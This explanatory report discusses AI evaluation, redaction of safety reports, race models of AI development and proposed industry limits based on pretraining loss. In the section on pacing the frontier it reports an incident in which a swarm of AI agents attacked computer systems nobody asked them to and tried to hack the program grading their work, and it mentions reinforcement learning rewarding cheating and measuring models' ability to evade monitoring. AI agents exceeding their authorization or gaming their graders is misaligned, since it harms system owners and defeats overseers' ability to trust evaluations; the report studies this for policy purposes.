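Drug regulation offers a tested way to review redactions. Before the European Medicines Agency publishes a company's clinical trial reports, the company marks and justifies each passage it considers commercially confidential, and the agency decides whether to accept the redaction. An independent reviewer could do the same for AI reports by asking whether a passage would help a competent rival and whether readers need it to judge the conclusion. If both are true, the reviewer could look for a less revealing version. For example, an estimate that methods had become 3.4 times as efficient in a year could appear as "between two and five times".

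Evaluators have already been given text that a developer redacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. But evaluators who see redacted text do not necessarily have the authority to restore it, and they do not always consider it their job to object. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026, states that METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence. Someone other than the evaluator should review the redactions, because the evaluator needs the company's goodwill for the next assessment.

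Disclosing the evidence confidentially to a government body would let more people see it without making it public. This works best if the officials understand the research, have a legal duty to keep it secret and do not want it for themselves. The NSA does not meet the last condition, because of its interest in code-breaking. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could read METR's full report and tell Byrne's committee whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The institute is part of the government that the committee is supposed to scrutinise, but it already works with Anthropic and has expertise that the committee lacks. The public would still have to take someone's word, but would no longer depend on a single evaluator that the company had invited.

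Redactions could also expire. If methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, many of the details that Anthropic removed in November 2026 will be much less useful to competitors a year later. SB 53 already requires companies to keep unredacted documents long enough for this, but it does not require them to publish anything later. Delayed publication would let outsiders check whether METR had judged the evidence well, but it would come too late to help a government that is deciding now whether to slow the research down.

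Companies can refuse all of these remedies more easily while evaluation is voluntary. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. An audit that companies could not leave would end the option to withdraw silently, which METR offered in the spring. Public or pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine. But a company that has to hand over every worrying measurement has a reason to stop measuring, so the law would also have to specify which measurements a developer must make.

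## How sharing and secrecy affect the pace of progress

Any rule about what developers must measure and disclose also affects how fast AI advances. Competitors can benefit directly from the methods a company publishes, and they can see from its published measurements how far ahead it is. Such disclosure may speed up the whole field or only bring the companies closer together, depending on who learns from whom.

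### A simple model of the gap

The following model is only an illustration. A leader is G months ahead of a follower. Each year the leader's own research would widen the gap by d months if the follower learned nothing from it. But the follower reads papers, hires people and distils the leader's models, and so closes a share s of the gap it had at the start of the year. The next year's gap is

G + d − sG

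The gap stops changing when sG equals d, so it settles at d/s.

With d = 4 months and s = 0.8, the follower ends up five months behind. If the leader then becomes more secretive and s falls to 0.5, the gap grows to 6.5 months after one year and 7.25 after two, and settles at eight. If internal-only models also doubled d to eight months, the gap would settle at sixteen.

In this model, both companies advance at the leader's speed once the gap has settled, so sharing affects how far behind the follower is but not how fast the frontier moves. The model's biggest flaw is that it leaves out what real leaders learn from followers. Moonshot worked out how to use Muon on large models and DeepSeek published GRPO, and richer companies were free to adopt both. Suppose a leader gains ten units of capability a year from its own research and two from its competitors' papers. If everyone stopped publishing,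 the leader would slow from twelve units a year to ten, even while its lead grew.

The model also treats s as fixed, although a follower with little compute or research of its own can't absorb much. In the model, the follower never overtakes the leader, but this does happen in practice. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of LessWrong comments begun in 2024, compares the two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI.

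nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. This would be a rival explanation for the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. DeepSeek had described the basic method publicly in January 2025, so if Anthropic was late, the reason was probably not that it lacked the idea. It may have needed time to build practice tasks and training systems, or have put its compute into other work.

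### Bostrom on openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the best-known analysis of these questions, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, since a developer can be open about some but not others.

Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. Letting another person use an existing idea costs almost nothing, so society gains when ideas are free. But a company has less reason to pay for research if its competitors share the benefit. Bostrom still thought openness would probably speed up AI progress. Whether that is desirable depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today may die before a slower transition benefits them, but for future generations a few years' delay matters much less than whether the transition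 goes well.

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the period just before very advanced AI arrives. A developer with a long lead can stop to test its system, or use a safety method that makes the system slower, and still finish first. Openness about code and science shortens the lead. A developer with a lead of only a few weeks loses the race if it spends two months on safety. He thought openness about capabilities might have the same effect, though he was less sure. To him, openness about safety techniques and developers' goals seemed good for both present and future people.

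The head start that Anthropic gave defenders in 2026 by restricting Mythos Preview lasted only about five months, until GLM-5.3 came out. But developers can still take some precautions that slow them down, even in close competition. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a November essay that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". This is OpenAI's own account, and the essay names no outside body that checked the pause.

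Bostrom's expectation about speed is much harder to test. The leading American developers have become far more secretive since 2017, and AI has advanced faster than before. But spending on compute has also grown enormously and AI now does part of the research, which could have hidden any slowdown caused by secrecy. Chinese developers also kept publishing methods throughout, so companies that had stopped sharing could still learn from others.

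### Why knowing the competition can make a race more dangerous

Bostrom's uncertainty about openness regarding capabilities relates to the race model he had built with Armstrong and Shulman. In the model, each team has a capability level and chooses a level of precautions, q, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus q wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − q. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − h, where h measures hostility.

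Suppose there are two teams, both know that one leads by Δ, and the leader chooses precautions q. The other team can win by cutting its own precautions to just under q − Δ. Winning that way is worth about q − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth q(1 − h). It therefore undercuts the leader whenever

q − Δ > q(1 − h), which means q > Δ/h

The leader anticipates this and limits its precautions (q) to Δ/h, its lead divided by the level of hostility, or takes full precautions if Δ/h is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum hostility (h = 1), it chooses q = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If hostility falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If hostility falls to 0.2, the leader takes full precautions and the chance falls to zero.

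The result changes if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and hostility is at its maximum. Taking fewer precautions then slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it does win. The balance comes at a precaution level of q = 0.5, which gives a 50% probability of disaster. When the teams know both capabilities, the average lead and the average precaution level are both one third, and the probability of disaster rises to 67%. The risk is higher because an informed leader has to protect itself against a rival that drops every precaution, while an uninformed team only weighs probabilities.

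These figures depend on strong assumptions, and several fit the AI industry badly. One is that the race happens once and has a single winner. In 2026 several companies sell frontier models and release new ones every few months, so a company that loses one round can usually keep competing, though that could change if one developer's AI began improving itself much faster than the others'. Another is that precautions bring no commercial benefit, but customers pay for models that behave reliably. A third is that only the winner can cause a disaster, but any company with a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could do serious damage, even if it has not released the model.

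The most important omission is agreements between the teams. Two companies might both slow down if each could verify the other's precautions, which would require them to know more about each other. Whether a disclosure intensifies a race or helps restrain it can therefore depend on whether anything constrains the companies. OpenAI took the risk of making such a disclosure in November 2026.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

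Pretraining loss measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen before. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging over every token in a text of N tokens gives the loss:

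L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.9, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens each time. Since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, researchers also call it log-perplexity.

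OpenAI had tracked this number privately since at least 2019. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on a part of its codebase that it keeps out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models, which is equivalent to perplexity falling from 2.7 to less than 2.3.

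Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because he thought that setting up shared safety measures across the industry was more urgent and would require a common metric of progress. He favored loss because he believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. For example, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76.

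Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in roughly five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

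Loss does not capture all AI progress, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss is not the same as a sevenfold acceleration in progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time, almost entirely through post-training. Looking only at loss makes 2023 to 2025 seem nearly stagnant and the later drop in loss seem more dramatic.

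The cause of the drop is also in dispute. AI may have started to speed up research on pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user proposes a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as outside analysts had reported. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements accumulated in the meantime, and then used chips it already had for a few progressively larger runs. If so, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up and should fade, whereas AI-driven research would keep the loss falling quickly. The first few models of 2027 should help show which explanation is right.

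Some of the drop may come from the test itself. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. The company also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which can shift the loss with no change in ability. Because the test consists of code, training on more code will lower the loss more than it would on ordinary prose. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artefact possible but doubts that it explains the curve.

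### The call for common limits

OpenAI published its figures with a proposal that responded to an earlier one from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

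Amodei wants to slow progress without halting training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that even an extra year or two would now be very valuable because researchers can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law would prevent such agreements. Third, governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian countries.

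Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race encourages recklessness, but objected to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whatever its motives, the leading company can most easily accept a rule that slows everyone equally. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly addressed this criticism by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. He also conceded that a company trying to lead on safety speeds up the field by being ahead.

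Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Companies would then agree on a further limit, and so on. Ana-Maria Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

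A fixed limit would also narrow the leader's advantage, because followers would keep catching up while the leader waited at the limit. In the gap model, this sets d to zero, and with s at 0.8 a five-month lead shrinks to one month after a year and to about six days after two. When the companies reach the milestone and the limit rises, several of them start again almost level. In the race model, a lead close to zero is the most dangerous position. The companies would therefore need to agree on the next limit before lifting the first.

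The followers might not be level in every respect, since a limit on finished models does not stop research. In a comment on Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman warns that a company would go on accumulating better methods during the pause. If it then left the agreement, perhaps because China had stolen its work, it could make a sudden leap. He would rather cap the compute that companies may use, which would slow research as well as large training runs. But better methods get more out of the same compute, so the cap would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

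### Kaplan's objections to loss as a limit

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and released Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the models that Kaplan used to illustrate this. The last column gives their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

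| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only ten points higher. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

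Developers can also change the number without changing the model much, by adjusting how they train the model or how they present the test to it. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that a company could easily raise its perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about, for instance by leaving the test's style of code out of the training data. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though he accepts that a company could deliberately sabotage this one. He also thinks a limit on pretraining alone is far too weak, and would begin with a complete stop to training until rules are agreed.

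Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He has a point, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that can include cheating. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, for example, attacked their grader. Pachocki partly anticipated the objection by referring to "other measurements" besides perplexity in his proposal, but he did not specify them. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies to check the results.

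Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own private code, so, according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the levels. The companies also divide text differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict.

The way a company divides text into tokens can greatly change the loss it reports. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company divides the text into 1,300 tokens and reports a loss of 0.92 per token, while the other divides it into 1,700 and reports 0.71. If both models improve by 10%, the first company's reported loss falls by 0.09 and the second's by 0.07, so the slopes differ too. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes these differences.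 OpenAI employees replied to such criticism that the adjustment was not hard, and that Pachocki had not been making a specific proposal. The companies would still need to run the test on the same text and keep that text out of everyone's training data.

### Sharing methods and sharing measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic released their loss curves without describing how they had lowered the loss. Both companies are in effect distinguishing methods, which would help competitors build better models, from measurements, which could help everyone agree on limits. The distinction is useful, but some disclosures belong to both categories.

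| What a company discloses | How it could speed up rivals | How it could support a joint limit |
|---|---|---|
| A pretraining recipe | They can copy it | Very little |
| Loss over time | It shows whether pretraining is still paying off | Outsiders can see progress speed up or slow down |
| Loss against training compute | It shows how much better the company's methods are | Outsiders can separate better methods from larger runs |
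| Scores of an unreleased model | They show what is achievable | Companies can tell who is near a limit |
| A method for monitoring AI agents | It may make their products more reliable | Everyone can meet the condition for going further |

OpenAI's loss curve can help competitors decide where to direct their research, even though it doesn't describe any methods. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a competitor looking at OpenAI's products could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains and that money was better spent on reinforcement learning. The curve shows that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve rapidly again with GPT-5.3. A competitor that learns this can shift compute to pretraining without first spending months finding out whether it is worthwhile. It still has to discover how to get the improvement, so OpenAI gives up much less of its advantage by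 publishing the curve than it would by publishing the method.

More informative measurements usually reveal more to competitors. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would do much to settle whether gw is right that OpenAI caught up simply by using chips it already had. Competitors could also learn from the plot how efficient OpenAI's methods are and roughly how large a run they would need to match it. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's autumn assessment because they could help other developers. METR adds that some of the removed passages were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

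Measurements with little technical detail are easier to share. In September, Anthropic released figures on the share of its research done by AI, the oversight of its agents and its division of compute. These figures would barely help an engineer at another company. Anthropic said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated to slow down, so publishing them repeatedly could show whether a company was keeping such an agreement. For example, if a company had promised to devote more compute to safety, the published share for safety should rise.

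To check whether a company has manipulated its loss, an evaluator has to see the training data, the test and how the company ran it. If the evaluator is bound by confidentiality, the public could get a verified number while the company's methods stay hidden from competitors. This depends on evaluators having more access than Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted to give them, and more freedom to say when a figure is misleading.

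Joint limits would also require companies to share some methods. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could cross a limit once they had a good enough way to monitor AI behaviour. If one company invented such a method and kept it secret, it could claim the right to go ahead while its competitors waited, which would give them a strong reason to abandon the agreement. Publishing the method would let every developer meet the condition. Amodei says his company's strategy has always relied on competitors adopting the safety techniques it publishes. But companies also treat techniques that make their products more reliable as a commercial advantage, and a monitor that lets developers trust a stronger model would be one of the most valuable. The agreement would therefore have to specify in advance who must share a method that allows developers to cross a limit.
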